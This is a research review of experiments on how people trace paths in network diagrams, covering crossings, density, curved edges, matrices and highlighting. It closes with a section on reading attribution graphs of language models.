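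Independent repetitions of the crossing-angle experiments are hard to find. In *Comparing the Readability of Graph Layouts using Eyetracking and Task-oriented Analysis*, Pohl, Schmitt and Diehl (2009) recorded the eye movements of 36 people, more than twice as many as in Huang's second study. But the study compared whole layouts, which differ in many properties besides crossing angle.

In *A machine learning approach for predicting human shortest path task performance*, Cai, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2022) used data from earlier experiments, including the one from 2014, to train models that predict how accurately and quickly people find a shortest path. Such models may predict performance well in similar drawings. But if sharp angles, narrow gaps and large numbers of crossings nearly always occur together in the training data, the models cannot learn which of them slows people down.

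## Edge density and the size of the network

Crossings, narrow gaps and sharp angles become more common as a network gains edges, so large, dense networks should be harder to trace. People make far more errors tracing these networks than they did in the experiments on crossing angle. But many people also give up, and it is then hard to tell from their answers whether they misread a line.

### Two measures of density

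Researchers measure the density of a network by dividing the number of edges either by the number of edges it could have or by the number of nodes. If at most one edge can join any two nodes, a network with n nodes has room for n(n − 1)/2 edges, which is 300 for 25 nodes and 15,225 for 175. The two measures drift apart as networks grow:

| Nodes | Edges | Edges per node | Share of possible edges |
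|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 2 | 16.7% |
| 175 | 350 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 175 | 2,538 | 14.5 | 16.7% |

Large networks in practical use tend to look like the second row. Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov (2017), in *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations*, reviewed 17 real datasets and found only one in which the first kind of density exceeded 0.2. Their experiment used a network of 258 cooking ingredients, with 1,090 edges joining ingredients that recipes often combine. It has about four edges per node, close to the average of the 17, but only 3.3 percent of the possible edges. They cite Melançon's argument that edges per node is the better measure for real networks because it depends less on the number of nodes.

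Moving the nodes in a drawing changes neither measure, because both describe the network itself, but it does change the local edge density around a path, which depends on where the edges run. Suppose a network has a group of 12 nodes that all connect to each other (66 edges), a chain of 38 nodes (37 edges), and one edge joining the two. The whole network has about two edges per node, but a reader tracing a path inside the group has dozens of distractor edges nearby, while a reader following the chain may have none.

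### How many crossings to expect

The number of crossings grows much faster than the number of edges. Suppose two straight edges have their endpoints at random positions in a square. With probability 11/36, one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so the edges can't cross. Otherwise, the points form a convex quadrilateral. There are three ways to pair its corners, and the edges cross only in the one that joins opposite corners. The probability of a crossing is therefore 25/36 × 1/3 = 25/108, or about 23 percent.

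Among 100 such edges, each crosses about 23 of the other 99 on average. Among 1,000 edges, each crosses about 231 others. The total number of crossings in the drawing rises from about 1,150 to about 115,600, so ten times as many edges produce about a hundred times as many crossings.

With this many crossings, even a small chance of switching lines at each one would matter. Suppose a reader switches at one crossing in a hundred. This rate is invented, because none of the experiments described so far measured the real one. On a path of three edges among 100 random ones, the reader meets about 69 crossings and follows the path without switching about half the time. Among 1,000 edges, the same path has about 693 crossings, and the reader follows it without switching less than once in a thousand attempts.

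Real layouts have far fewer crossings than random placement. Spring layouts keep edges short, and short edges cross fewer others. Straight edges that share a node also can't cross each other. *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows a drawing with 25 nodes and 50 edges that has 57 crossings, while 50 random edges would have about 284. Edges in the drawing average 2.3 crossings each, instead of 11.

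No layout can remove all the crossings from a dense network, though. *The Census-Stub Graph Invariant Descriptor* (2024) puts the limit for effective node-link diagrams at around three edges per node, because above that some edges have to cross. The exact maximum for a drawing of n nodes without crossings is 3n − 6 edges, or 768 for the 258 ingredients. Deleting one edge at every crossing would leave a drawing without crossings, so any drawing of the 1,090 edges must have at least 322 crossings. The true minimum is probably much higher.

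### Shortest paths in networks of 25 to 175 nodes

Yoghourdjian and colleagues wanted to know how large a network can get before people can no longer find a shortest path in it. They cite a survey of 152 experiments with node-link diagrams, most of which used fairly small and sparse networks.

The researchers generated 42 networks with 25 to 175 nodes and two, four or six edges per node, and drew them with a spring-like layout. Two marked nodes lay on opposite sides of each drawing. Twenty-two people with a background in computer science had to report how many nodes lay between the marked nodes on the shortest path. The correct number was always between one and six, and participants could also answer "unsure". They could not highlight anything, and the researchers asked them not to trace lines with the mouse.

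These are the smallest networks for which more than half of the answers were wrong or "unsure":

| Edges per node | Nodes | Edges | Edges in the next smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 | 200 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 | 150 |

Yoghourdjian and colleagues conclude that people have serious difficulty with networks of more than 50 nodes at high density and more than 100 at low density. The edge counts suggest a simpler rule for these drawings, since people began to fail more often than they succeeded at around 200 edges at all three densities. The share of possible edges present at that point varied much more, from 4 percent in the sparsest networks to 24 percent in the densest. The figure of 200 is rough because network sizes went up in steps of 25 nodes, with only two networks for each combination of size and density.

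The researchers also combined accuracy, time and rated difficulty into one hardness score for each drawing, and looked for the properties that best predicted it. The number of edges, the number of nodes and the total number of crossings each explained about 70 percent of the variation in this score. The number of crossings on the shortest paths explained 47 percent, while the length and straightness of those paths were poor predictors.

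Ware and colleagues found that crossings on the path mattered more, but their networks were small and people rarely answered wrongly. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suggest that people in the easier experiment found the right path quickly, so their response time depended on that path's properties, whereas people in the harder one searched many other paths first.

That explanation is plausible, but the range of sizes would favour whole-drawing measures whether or not it is correct. The largest networks had seven times as many nodes as the smallest, and almost everything that makes a drawing difficult increases with size. The analysis also did not include the edges around each path, so it can't show whether local density would have predicted difficulty better.

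False attachment was also possible in these drawings. In the 25-node example, edges pass across nodes in six places. The total number of these overlaps predicted hardness at 68 percent, almost as well as the number of edges did. But the number of overlaps also rises with the size of the network, so the correlation doesn't show that people mistook passing edges for attached ones.

### Signs that people gave up

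The sample sizes behind the published correlations imply that people answered "unsure" in 300 of the 924 trials. The share rose from 22 percent in trials with two edges per node to 28 percent with four and 47 percent with six.

Response times support the same conclusion. With two or four edges per node, people took longer as the number of nodes increased, but with six they did not. When Yoghourdjian and colleagues excluded the "unsure" answers, response time rose with the number of nodes at all three densities. People had apparently decided that the task was hopeless for some of the large, dense drawings and quickly answered "unsure".

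Some people may have stopped trying without admitting it. The researchers measured pupil size, which tends to rise with mental effort, and electrical activity in the brain. Even in trials where people gave a number, pupil size and most of the brain measures rose with difficulty but fell in the hardest drawings. Screen brightness does not explain the fall, because drawings with more lines are darker and should have made pupils larger. The brain recordings are weaker evidence because they were noisy and the analysis covered only the last five seconds before each answer.

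In networks with six edges per node and at least 75 nodes, people were right in about 17 percent of trials. Random guessing among six answers would produce the same rate, but people could answer "unsure" instead of guessing. If they did so in half of those trials, about a third of the numbers they gave were correct. Perhaps they could still follow some of the lines. They may also have guessed low numbers because they knew that paths in dense networks are usually short.

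### Comparison with matrices

An adjacency matrix shows a network as a table with the same nodes along its rows and columns. A mark in a cell means an edge joins the row's node to the column's. To trace a path, a reader finds a mark in the first node's row, looks up the node for that column, goes to that node's row and repeats. This is laborious, but a matrix has no lines to confuse. If dense networks are difficult because readers misread the lines, density should hinder readers of node-link diagrams more than readers of matrices.

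*A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) compared the two representations on seven tasks, using random networks with 20, 50 or 100 nodes at three densities. With more than 20 nodes, people did better with matrices on most tasks. The exception was path finding, where they consistently did better with node-link diagrams.

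Later accounts of this result conflict. *Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs* (Fekete, 2014) summarizes the experiment and again lists path finding as the exception. But *Ecological Validity in Quantitative User Studies* (Okoe and Jianu, 2015) reports that matrices outperformed node-link diagrams on all seven tasks when networks were large and dense. *Developing and Evaluating Quilts for the Depiction of Large Layered Graphs* (Bae and Watson, 2025), a study from 2011, likewise reports that the advantage of node-link diagrams disappeared at 100 nodes. The original researchers' summaries deserve more weight, although node-link diagrams could have been better for path finding overall and still worse in the largest networks.

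Ghoniem and colleagues apparently calculated density as the square root of the number of edges divided by the square of the number of nodes. Okoe and Jianu give the densities in that study as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and Yoghourdjian and colleagues give its densest network as 100 nodes and 3,600 edges. These figures fit the formula, since 3,600 divided by the square of 100 is 0.36, and the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. The networks with 100 nodes would then have had 400, 1,600 and 3,600 edges. A reader who took 0.2 to mean a fifth of the possible edges would expect 990 edges instead of 400.

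Even 400 edges is about twice the number at which Yoghourdjian's participants began to fail. Ghoniem's participants could highlight nodes to help them, and their question was probably easier. According to Okoe and Jianu, they had to say whether a path existed, not how long the shortest one was. In a random network with 100 nodes and 400 edges, a path connects almost any two nodes, so a reader who mistakenly switched lines could easily reach the target by another route and still answer correctly.

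Bae and Watson point out that extra edges can make a path easier to find because they create more paths. They tested this with quilts, which are compact matrices for networks whose nodes form layers. When they doubled the share of possible edges between neighbouring layers from 25 to 50 percent, the average time to find an acceptable path fell from 61 to 45 seconds. Quilts have no crossing lines, so the extra edges could help people find a path without making any line harder to follow. In a node-link diagram, they would also add crossings and narrow the gaps between lines.

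Their second experiment included node-link diagrams and centred matrices, which show the nodes along the diagonal instead of beside the rows and columns, to make paths easier to follow. People took an average of 58 seconds to find a path with node-link diagrams and 71 with centred matrices. With 200 nodes, the times were 71 and 84 seconds. The experiment did not include ordinary matrices, so it can't show directly whether node-link diagrams keep their advantage over ordinary matrices in networks of that size.

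Node-link diagrams also worked better for path tasks in sparse networks in other follow-up experiments. *Matrices or Node-Link Diagrams?* (Keller, Eckert and Clarkson, 2006) tested small networks from applications such as engineering. *Evaluating Perceptually Complementary Views* (2017) reports that participants in that experiment found edges and paths significantly faster with node-link diagrams. In the ingredients experiment by Okoe and colleagues, about 50 people per display had up to 60 seconds to estimate the length of a shortest path. Those using node-link diagrams were more accurate, and those using matrices answered faster only because many gave up early.

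Okoe and Jianu retested two tasks on which matrices had outperformed node-link diagrams in large networks: deciding whether two nodes share an edge and whether they share a neighbour. This time people could drag the nodes of the node-link diagram, which shows where each edge ends. Ninety people took part, half with each display, and those using node-link diagrams were more accurate on both tasks. Okoe and Jianu attribute the earlier result mainly to people's inability to move nodes. If they are right, people had been unsure which node a line led to. But Okoe and Jianu also replaced the random network with a real one and reordered the matrix, so dragging may not fully explain the new result.

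### Drawn distance and network distance

One drawing of a network can be much harder to read than another, even though both have the same density. In *Stress in Graph Drawings*, Mooney, Miller and colleagues (2025) varied stress, the mismatch between how far apart nodes are on the page and how many edges separate them.

For each pair of nodes, the usual stress formula takes the difference between their distance on the page and their distance in the network, squares it and divides it by the square of the network distance. The stress is the sum of the results. Suppose A connects to B and B to C, each by an edge one unit long. If the three nodes lie in order on a straight line, A and C are two units apart on the page and two edges apart in the network, so the stress is zero. If the path folds back so that C is half a unit from A, that pair adds (0.5 − 2)² / 2², or about 0.56. Enlarging a drawing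 changes its stress, so Mooney and colleagues used a version that does not depend on the drawing's size, scored so that 1 means no stress.

The study used drawings of networks with 10, 25 and 50 nodes at nine stress levels from 0.4 to 0.8. Thirty-six people judged the length of the shortest path between two marked nodes in 27 of these drawings. They could choose two, three, four or five edges, or answer "I am unable to work this out".

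Average accuracy at the nine levels rose almost in a straight line as stress fell, with a correlation of 0.97. Averaging removes much of the variation between people and between drawings, so stress would predict a single answer much less well. The correlation fell from 0.94 in networks with 10 nodes to 0.80 in those with 50. Mooney and colleagues expect stress to make little difference in networks with far more than 100 nodes, because the task would be too hard in any layout.

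People gave up more often on drawings with high stress. They spent the longest on drawings with moderate stress and on networks with 25 nodes. Mooney and colleagues suggest that people needed little time for the easy drawings and quickly gave up on the hard ones. Yoghourdjian's participants also seem to have given up quickly on the densest networks.

The drawings with less stress also tended to have fewer crossings, more even edge lengths and wider angles between edges at the nodes, so these features may have helped rather than low stress itself. In high-stress drawings, some connected nodes are far apart, and the long edges between them are more likely to cross other edges.

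The nine drawings with 25 nodes and a stress score of 0.60 were harder than expected from that score. In eight of them, part of the shortest path lay on top of another edge. This is the extreme case of a sharp crossing, with no angle or gap between the lines, so a reader may be unable to tell where either one goes. In five of the nine, an edge ran across one of the marked nodes without connecting to it. Mooney and colleagues had made the other nodes transparent so that people could see edges passing behind them, but the two marked nodes were opaque.

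These overlaps could have led people to the wrong nodes, and one participant complained that it was "difficult to see which node they terminated on". However, the researchers looked for an explanation only after noticing the low accuracy, which they calculated from just four answers per drawing. People who can't see where a line goes may also choose "unable" instead of following the wrong line.

### What a wrong number can reveal

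A person who reads every line correctly and counts correctly can't report a path shorter than the shortest one, so overlooking a shorter route only produces answers that are too high. Wrong-edge errors and false attachments can produce answers that are too high or too low, because a nonexistent connection may act as a shortcut. If people gave more low answers than guessing and miscounting could explain, they probably misread lines.

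The published accuracy figures do not allow this check. Yoghourdjian and colleagues treated all wrong numbers alike, and so did Mooney and colleagues. Okoe and colleagues gave partial credit based on how far an answer was from the truth, but ignored whether it was too high or too low. If the true answer was four, both three and five scored 0.75. Partial credit also rewards guessing. Someone who always answered three without looking at the drawing would average 0.75 on an equal mix of paths with two, three and four edges.

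Accuracy would fall steeply if readers had a small chance of switching lines at every crossing, or if the search became too long for them to finish or remember, so a steep fall doesn't show that people followed the wrong lines. Response times can help identify people who gave up, since they tend to answer quickly, but a person who confidently follows the wrong line may also answer quickly.

Bae and Watson's first experiment came close to recording wrong-edge errors directly. Participants clicked their way along a path, and the software highlighted a node or link only if they could reach it from the last one they had clicked. A click on an unreachable node would have suggested that the participant had misread a connection. The software did not add such clicks to the path, so these errors took up time but did not lead to wrong answers. Bae and Watson analysed how long participants took and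 whether they found a path, but not how often they made such clicks. Counting these clicks in a node-link diagram would show how often readers follow a connection that isn't there.

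## Tests of drawing and highlighting methods

Designers can try to help readers follow the right line by moving the nodes, drawing the edges differently, or having software highlight the relevant edges. Researchers have tested several of these methods on people, but mostly by comparing response times and overall error rates. These measures reveal more about whether a method helped than about which mistakes it prevented.

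### Layouts with larger crossing angles

When two edges cross at a larger angle, the lines leaving the crossing separate sooner and are easier to tell apart. The strictest method is the right-angle-crossing drawing, in which every crossing is exactly 90 degrees. Dense networks can't be drawn this way with straight edges, because two edges that both cross a third at right angles are parallel and can't cross each other. Such a drawing can have at most 4n − 10 edges for n nodes. The network of 258 cooking ingredients in the experiment by Okoe and colleagues has 1,090 edges, which is more than its limit of 1,022. Bent edges avoid the limit, but people made more errors with them in Purchase's 1997 experiment.

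Making lines cross at exact right angles probably helps readers little. In the controlled experiment on crossing angle, readers performed as well with 70-degree crossings as with no crossings, so widening a 10-degree crossing to 70 degrees should provide most of the benefit of a right angle.

In *Improving multiple aesthetics produces better graph drawings*, Huang, Eades and colleagues (2013) tested a less strict method that aims for small gains in several properties at once, because fully optimizing one property tends to worsen others. In an earlier experiment by Purchase, all but one of eight layout methods with different aims had produced similar performance.

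Their program starts from an ordinary spring layout and adds two forces. The first acts at every crossing and pulls the ends of each edge parallel to the other edge, with a strength proportional to the cosine of the crossing angle. The force is at 98 percent of its full strength at 10 degrees, 34 percent at 70 degrees, and zero at 90 degrees. The second force spreads out the edges around each node. It grows as the angle between neighbouring edges departs from the ideal, which is 90 degrees for a node with four edges.

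Huang and colleagues drew 6,138 networks of 10 to 50 nodes with and without the extra forces. With the forces, the average crossing angle rose only from 65.8 to 69.1 degrees, but the average number of crossings fell from 31 to 23. Forty-three students then looked for shortest paths in both versions of 100 of these networks. With the forces, they took 13.86 seconds on average instead of 15.81, and gave wrong answers in 10.5 percent of trials instead of 13.0.

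The smaller number of crossings may explain most of the time saved. In Huang and Huang's regression, which used networks of similar size, each crossing added 0.21 seconds, so eight fewer would save 1.7 seconds. By the regression's uncertain estimate for angle, the extra three degrees would save another 0.4 seconds. The total of 2.1 seconds is close to the observed 1.95 seconds, but this is partly luck, because the average differences in crossings and angle describe all 6,138 networks rather than the 100 that people saw.

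The errors are harder to interpret because participants reported only the length of the path. Huang and colleagues also kept drawings in which an edge ran too close to a node or another edge for people to tell them apart, so false attachment remained possible in both layouts. The method increased computing time from 1.1 to 6.6 seconds per drawing.

### Curved edges

When edges are straight, the positions of the nodes fix the angles at which the edges leave each node. If two neighbours of a node lie in almost the same direction, their edges start close together and a reader can easily follow the wrong one. A curved edge can leave in a different direction. For example, if two straight 20-centimetre edges leave a node 6 degrees apart, the gap between them is about one millimetre at one centimetre from the node. If one of them is redrawn as a circular arc that leaves 30 degrees farther from the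 other, the gap at the same distance is about six millimetres.

But curves that separate edges at a node can still make them slower to trace. The arc swings as far as 2.7 centimetres from the straight line, which can make it cross edges that the straight line would have missed. It also leaves its starting node at 30 degrees to the direction of the node it leads to. Readers tend to try edges that head towards the target first, so they may try this one late. Good continuity is also a less reliable guide because the line keeps turning.

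In *A User Study on Curved Edges in Graph Visualization* (2012), Xu, Rooney and colleagues asked 28 people whether a path of two edges joined two marked nodes. The networks had 20, 50 or 100 nodes, and the nodes stayed in the same places while the edges changed. These are the results, with the shape of each curve calculated from the researchers' instructions for drawing it:

| Edges | Length compared with a straight edge | Greatest distance from the straight line | Average time | Correct answers |
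|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 100% | None | 5.2 seconds | 84.5% |
| Slightly curved | 107% | 15% of the distance between the nodes | 6.4 seconds | 82.4% |
| Heavily curved | 138% | 43% of the distance between the nodes | 7.3 seconds | 67.5% |

The question had only two possible answers, so people could get about 50 percent right by guessing. If they guessed whenever they couldn't work out the answer, the 67.5 percent accuracy with heavily curved edges means they worked it out in only about 35 percent of trials. The same calculation gives about 69 percent for straight edges and 65 percent for slightly curved ones.

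Crossings can't easily explain the drop, because their number did not differ significantly between the two kinds of curve. Extra length alone can't explain the slowing either, because a slightly curved edge is only 7 percent longer than a straight one, but people took 23 percent longer to answer.

Xu and colleagues think that length and the smoothness of the path both matter. Their program chose at random which side each edge curved towards. Suppose a path runs through three nodes in a straight row. With straight edges, it passes through the middle node without turning. If the edges are slightly curved and both bulge upwards, the path comes down into the middle node at 45 degrees and leaves upwards at 45 degrees, a turn of 90 degrees. With heavily curved edges, the turn is 120 degrees. The path runs smoothly through the node only if the edges bulge to opposite sides, which happens half the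 time when the sides are chosen at random.

In Lombardi drawings, edges are circular arcs spaced at equal angles around each node. Xu and colleagues tested an approximate version on 65 other people, who answered questions about paths, neighbours and the number of edges at a node. People took an average of 8.7 seconds with arcs and 9.2 with straight edges, which was not a significant difference, but 12.8 with slightly curved edges. Overall accuracy was similar. On the question about two-edge paths, though, people were right in 80 percent of trials with arcs, 86 percent with straight edges and 91 percent with slight curves. The result for slight curves is surprising because they had not improved accuracy in the first experiment. Each person saw only one kind of edge, so differences between the groups may have contributed.

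Purchase, Hamer and colleagues, in *On The Usability of Lombardi Graph Drawings*, tested two approximate Lombardi layouts on 69 people in the same year. One kept the node positions of a spring layout and replaced its straight edges with arcs. The other also moved the nodes to suit the arcs. The networks had 20 or 40 nodes. These are the error rates and average times:

| Task | Straight edges | Arcs, with spring positions | Arcs, with nodes moved |
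|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the shortest path | 8.2%, 11.9 seconds | 12.1%, 14.8 seconds | 23.9%, 13.5 seconds |
| Number of neighbours that two nodes share | 19.0%, 13.5 seconds | 31.0%, 14.5 seconds | 28.1%, 15.6 seconds |
| Which of three nodes has the most edges | 14.0%, 7.4 seconds | 17.0%, 7.9 seconds | 7.8%, 7.9 seconds |

When the layout could move the nodes, people made about half as many errors when comparing how many edges the nodes had. That task only requires telling edges apart where they leave a node. When people had to follow edges to their other ends, they made more errors with arcs (12.1 percent) than with straight lines (8.2 percent), but the difference was not significant. In interviews, some said that straight lines were easier to follow over long distances and made "no detours".

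The second task comes close to testing for wrong-edge errors, because a reader who follows an edge to the wrong node may count a shared neighbour that does not exist. But a reader may also overlook a real one, and Purchase and colleagues report only whether answers were right, not which error readers made. Each combination of task and layout also used a different set of eight networks, so some of the difference may come from the networks rather than the curves.

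Bundling draws edges with similar routes as a merged strand. This can make unconnected nodes look connected, because the reader can't see which node each edge entering the strand leads to.

### Gaps, partly drawn edges and colours

Other methods leave the nodes where they are and change only how the edges look. Where two identical edges cross, the reader sees four line segments meet and has to work out which ones belong to the same edge. A program can make this clearer by drawing one edge over the other with an outline in the background colour. The outline leaves a gap in the lower edge, so only the upper edge is unbroken at the crossing.

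A reader following the lower edge has to jump the gap. The gap's length is the combined width of the upper line and its outline, divided by the sine of the crossing angle. If that width is 8 pixels, the gap is 8 pixels long at 90 degrees, 16 at 30 degrees and 46 at 10 degrees. It would be about 80 pixels long in the opening example, where the edges cross at just under 6 degrees. The gaps are therefore longest where edges cross at the smallest angles, which is where readers most need help. An edge that passes under many others can also break up into dashes.

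An outline around a node, like Dawson's halo, addresses false attachment, where an edge that passes a node seems to connect to it. Xu and colleagues instead gave nodes and edges different colours and drew passing edges over the nodes, so that readers could see the line continue. Dawson, McGrenere and colleagues (2011), in *Ephemeral Paths*, let people switch on arrowheads that marked the ends of each edge, because participants in early trials couldn't tell whether an edge stopped at a node or went underneath. Most people switched the arrowheads on only briefly, since they added clutter. Several of Purchase's participants also said in interviews that they couldn't tell whether some edges were attached to a node, whichever layout they were using.

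Drawing only a piece at each end of an edge, and leaving the middle blank, removes most of the crossings. If the program draws a quarter of the edge at each end, a crossing remains only where it falls on the drawn part of both edges. About a quarter of the crossings would remain if they were spread evenly along the edges.

The drawback is clear in the four-node example, where the edge from A to D drops only one centimetre over twenty. Its first quarter ends five centimetres to the right of A and a quarter of a centimetre lower. The reader then has to cross ten centimetres of blank space to one of two pieces. A reader who continues exactly level, instead of sloping down by about 3 degrees, lands on the piece that leads to C. The reader can therefore still follow the wrong edge after the crossing is removed, and now has no line to check against. Readers would rarely confuse the pieces of edges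 that cross near a right angle, because the pieces would point in very different directions, but those crossings cause little trouble even when the edges are drawn in full.

Colour can distinguish two lines without removing part of either. A program can list every pair of edges that cross at a sharp angle or run close together, then give the two edges in each pair different colours. Edges that are unlikely to be confused can share a colour, so a large drawing may need only a few. The calculation in Edge-Path Bundling already produces a suitable list by flagging edges that come close at an angle below 7.5 degrees.

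If the edge from A to D is blue and the edge from B to C is orange, a reader who leaves A on a blue line and arrives at C on an orange one can tell that they switched edges. Colour would also help a reader whose eyes landed on the wrong edge after a long movement, because that edge would be the wrong colour. But if ten edges cross one another sharply, they need ten colours, which are hard to tell apart on thin lines. Some readers also have difficulty distinguishing colours, and the designer can no longer use edge colour to show other information.

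These arguments are mainly geometric. No test of gaps, partly drawn edges or colours seems to count wrong-edge errors separately. Such a test could show people the start of one edge and ask them to click the node where it ends. Comparing the same drawing with and without the method would show whether people still click the node at the end of a neighbouring line.

### Links drawn on a matrix

Readers of an adjacency matrix don't have to untangle lines, but they have to look up a new row or column at each step of a path. Adding lines to the matrix could make those steps easier. If the lines are horizontal and vertical, they cross only at right angles, and lines in neighbouring rows or columns never converge.

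A reader can still mistake a crossing for a bend in a single edge and turn onto the other line. *Edge Visual Encodings in Matrix-Based Diagrams* (Sansen, Bourqui and colleagues, 2015) compared four ways of drawing the edges, with the nodes in the same order each time. The first was an ordinary matrix with full rows and columns. In the second, the strips representing the row and column stopped where they met. The third replaced the strips with a line that turned at a right angle, with a small square marking the turn. The fourth used a curved line without a square.

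The networks had 50 or 100 nodes, and the shortest path between the marked nodes had four edges. Participants had three minutes to select a path of any length. Twenty-seven people took part, but Sansen and colleagues excluded seven who had left between a third and half of the tasks unfinished. Average error rates for the remaining twenty were between 7 and 16 percent, lowest with right-angled lines and highest with the ordinary matrix. The differences in errors and time were not significant.

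Sansen and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too easy to reveal a difference. Excluding the people who had the most trouble would also have made a difference harder to find, and each remaining participant saw each kind of drawing only eight times. The experiment therefore does not show that the four methods work equally well. Of the participants, 47.6 percent preferred the right-angled line with a square, and only 4.8 percent preferred the curve. Participants complained that curves made bends and crossings hard to distinguish.

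The experiment could not count wrong-edge errors in the final answers because the software accepted an edge only if it continued a path the participant had started. A participant who misread a line could lose time or fail to finish, but they could not submit a connection that did not exist.

*MatLink* (2007) combines an ordinary matrix with links drawn along its borders and feedback about how nodes are related as the reader moves the pointer. In an experiment, it had significant advantages over conventional displays for most tasks, especially those that involved paths. Because it adds both links and feedback, the comparison can't show how much the links alone helped.

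Other methods draw whole paths on a matrix, but the evidence for them is weaker. *Path Visualization for Adjacency Matrices* reports two case studies and an informal user study. *Matrix Snap&Go* (2024) demonstrates an interactive method with test runs on artificial networks and an example using citations. All of these methods also share the main drawback of a matrix, which is the space it takes up, since every node needs its own row and column even if it has only one edge.

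### Highlighting the edges of a selected node

Software that displays a network has a list of its edges, so it doesn't need to trace them. When a reader selects A, the program can look up every edge that ends at A and highlight those edges and the nodes at their other ends. If D lights up and C does not, the reader knows that A connects to D without following the line.

Highlighting one node's edges removes several causes of error. The distractor edges fade into the background. If the edges are straight, the highlighted ones can't cross each other, because they all start at the same node. Highlighting the end nodes also prevents false attachment, since a node that an edge only passes isn't highlighted. If the program highlights only the edges, the reader still has to see where each one ends.

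Following a longer path requires several selections. In a network with twice as many edges as nodes, each node has four neighbours on average. To see every node within two edges of A, a reader might have to make five selections, one for A and one for each of its four neighbours. Three edges could take seventeen selections, and the reader has to remember which nodes have already been checked. The program can instead highlight everything within three edges at once, but that may be about fifty nodes. The reader then has to trace paths inside the highlighted part, where edges can still cross.

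Ware and Bobrow (2004) tested highlighting by motion in *Motion to Support Rapid Interactive Queries on Node-link Diagrams* and found that people answered faster and made fewer errors with it than with static highlighting. Their later paper, *Supporting visual queries on medium sized node-link diagrams*, describes the method. When the reader selects a node, the program searches outwards from it along the edges and makes the part of the network it finds move back and forth. They designed the method for diagrams with up to a few thousand nodes, whereas a typical static diagram has fewer than 30.

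In Ware and Bobrow's tests, as Dawson and colleagues summarise them, the advantage of motion over colour and size disappeared in the second study, which included the time people spent interacting with the diagram. Combining motion with static highlighting was slightly better than either alone. People answered the hardest questions faster than easier ones because they found them too hard and gave up.

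Dawson and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 32 people. Each drawing had 300 nodes and 600 edges, well above the roughly 200 edges at which Yoghourdjian's participants began to fail. People had up to a minute to find how many edges, always between two and five, separated a black node from the nearest blue one. The drawings had no highlighting, static highlighting with darker and thicker edges, "ephemeral" highlighting, or both kinds. With ephemeral highlighting, the relevant part appeared first and the rest faded in over ten seconds.

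Half of the participants saw everything within three edges of the black node highlighted. When the blue node was inside that area, all three kinds of highlighting made people faster and reduced errors. When it was outside, people were still faster, but only static highlighting and the combination significantly reduced errors. Partial highlighting seems to have helped because people could start from the edge of the highlighted area or count back towards it.

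The other sixteen people saw highlighted paths to nodes of one colour. Highlighting again made people faster and more accurate when the paths led to blue nodes, and they did no worse than with no highlighting when the paths led to green nodes, which were irrelevant. However, participants knew that the highlighting might lead to green nodes, and they could see the colour at the end of the path. A program that highlighted a plausible but wrong path might mislead people more if nothing at the end showed that it was wrong.

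Twenty-seven of the 32 participants ranked drawings without highlighting last, and 20 liked the combination best. Ephemeral highlighting alone was the fastest method when it showed the right paths, but there were signs that people made more errors with it than with the combination. Once the rest of the network has faded in, nothing marks the path, so the reader has to remember it or trace it.

Participants reported only a number of edges, so the experiment can't show how many of the prevented errors were wrong-edge errors. It also tested highlighting that covered several steps, and participants still had to do some tracing. A direct test of one-step lookup would ask people to name all the neighbours of a node in a dense drawing, with and without highlighting. Each named node that was not a neighbour would count as a false connection.

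## Misread dependencies in attribution graphs of language models

Researchers use attribution graphs to work out how a language model produced a particular output. Each edge links a cause to its effect, so a reader who follows the wrong line gets the explanation wrong. The graphs are much larger than the networks in most path-tracing experiments, but their readers usually have software that can look up connections. How often they misread a line probably depends on how much they use that software instead of tracing lines by eye.

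### From a prompt to a graph

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Attention components move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. The units inside an MLP, called neurons, are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things.

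Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network to imitate the MLPs using features. They call it a cross-layer transcoder because a feature in one layer can contribute to the output of all later MLPs. Few features are active at once. In the largest version for a small 18-layer research model, an average of 88 of the 10 million features were active at each token.

Replacing the MLPs with this network gives an imperfect copy of the model. The copy chose the same next token as the original for about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add corrections wherever the copy and the original differ, so that their outputs match exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The other nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the likely next tokens. A feature that is active at two tokens has two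 nodes.

An edge from node s to node t has this weight:

weight = activity of s × strength of the connection from s to t

If the weight is negative, s suppresses t. Ameisen and colleagues keep the model's attention patterns fixed for the prompt, so the effects on a feature add together. Its total input is the sum of the weights on its incoming edges, and it is active if that total exceeds a threshold.

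When the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the reason the model used that word, presumably that it also followed "Aunt". A reader can therefore follow every line correctly and still miss a dependency in the model. A wrong-edge error, by contrast, is a mistake about the graph itself.

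### Pruning and size

A ten-token prompt with 88 active features per token has about 880 feature nodes, which form about 387,000 pairs. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active features per token, which would give the same prompt 2,350 nodes and 2.8 million pairs. Not every pair can have an edge, because effects run only from earlier layers to later ones and never back to an earlier token. Even so, short prompts can have millions of edges, according to Ameisen and colleagues.

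They reduce the graph in four steps:

1. They ignore the signs of the weights and divide each node's incoming weights by their total. Each weight becomes a share of the node's input.
2. They calculate each node's influence on the output by multiplying the shares along every path from the node to the output and adding up the results. If S is the matrix of shares and I the identity matrix, the influences between all pairs of nodes are S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I.
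3. They rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the highest ones, up to 80 percent of the total.
4. They score each remaining edge by its share multiplied by the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the highest ones, up to about 98 percent of the total.

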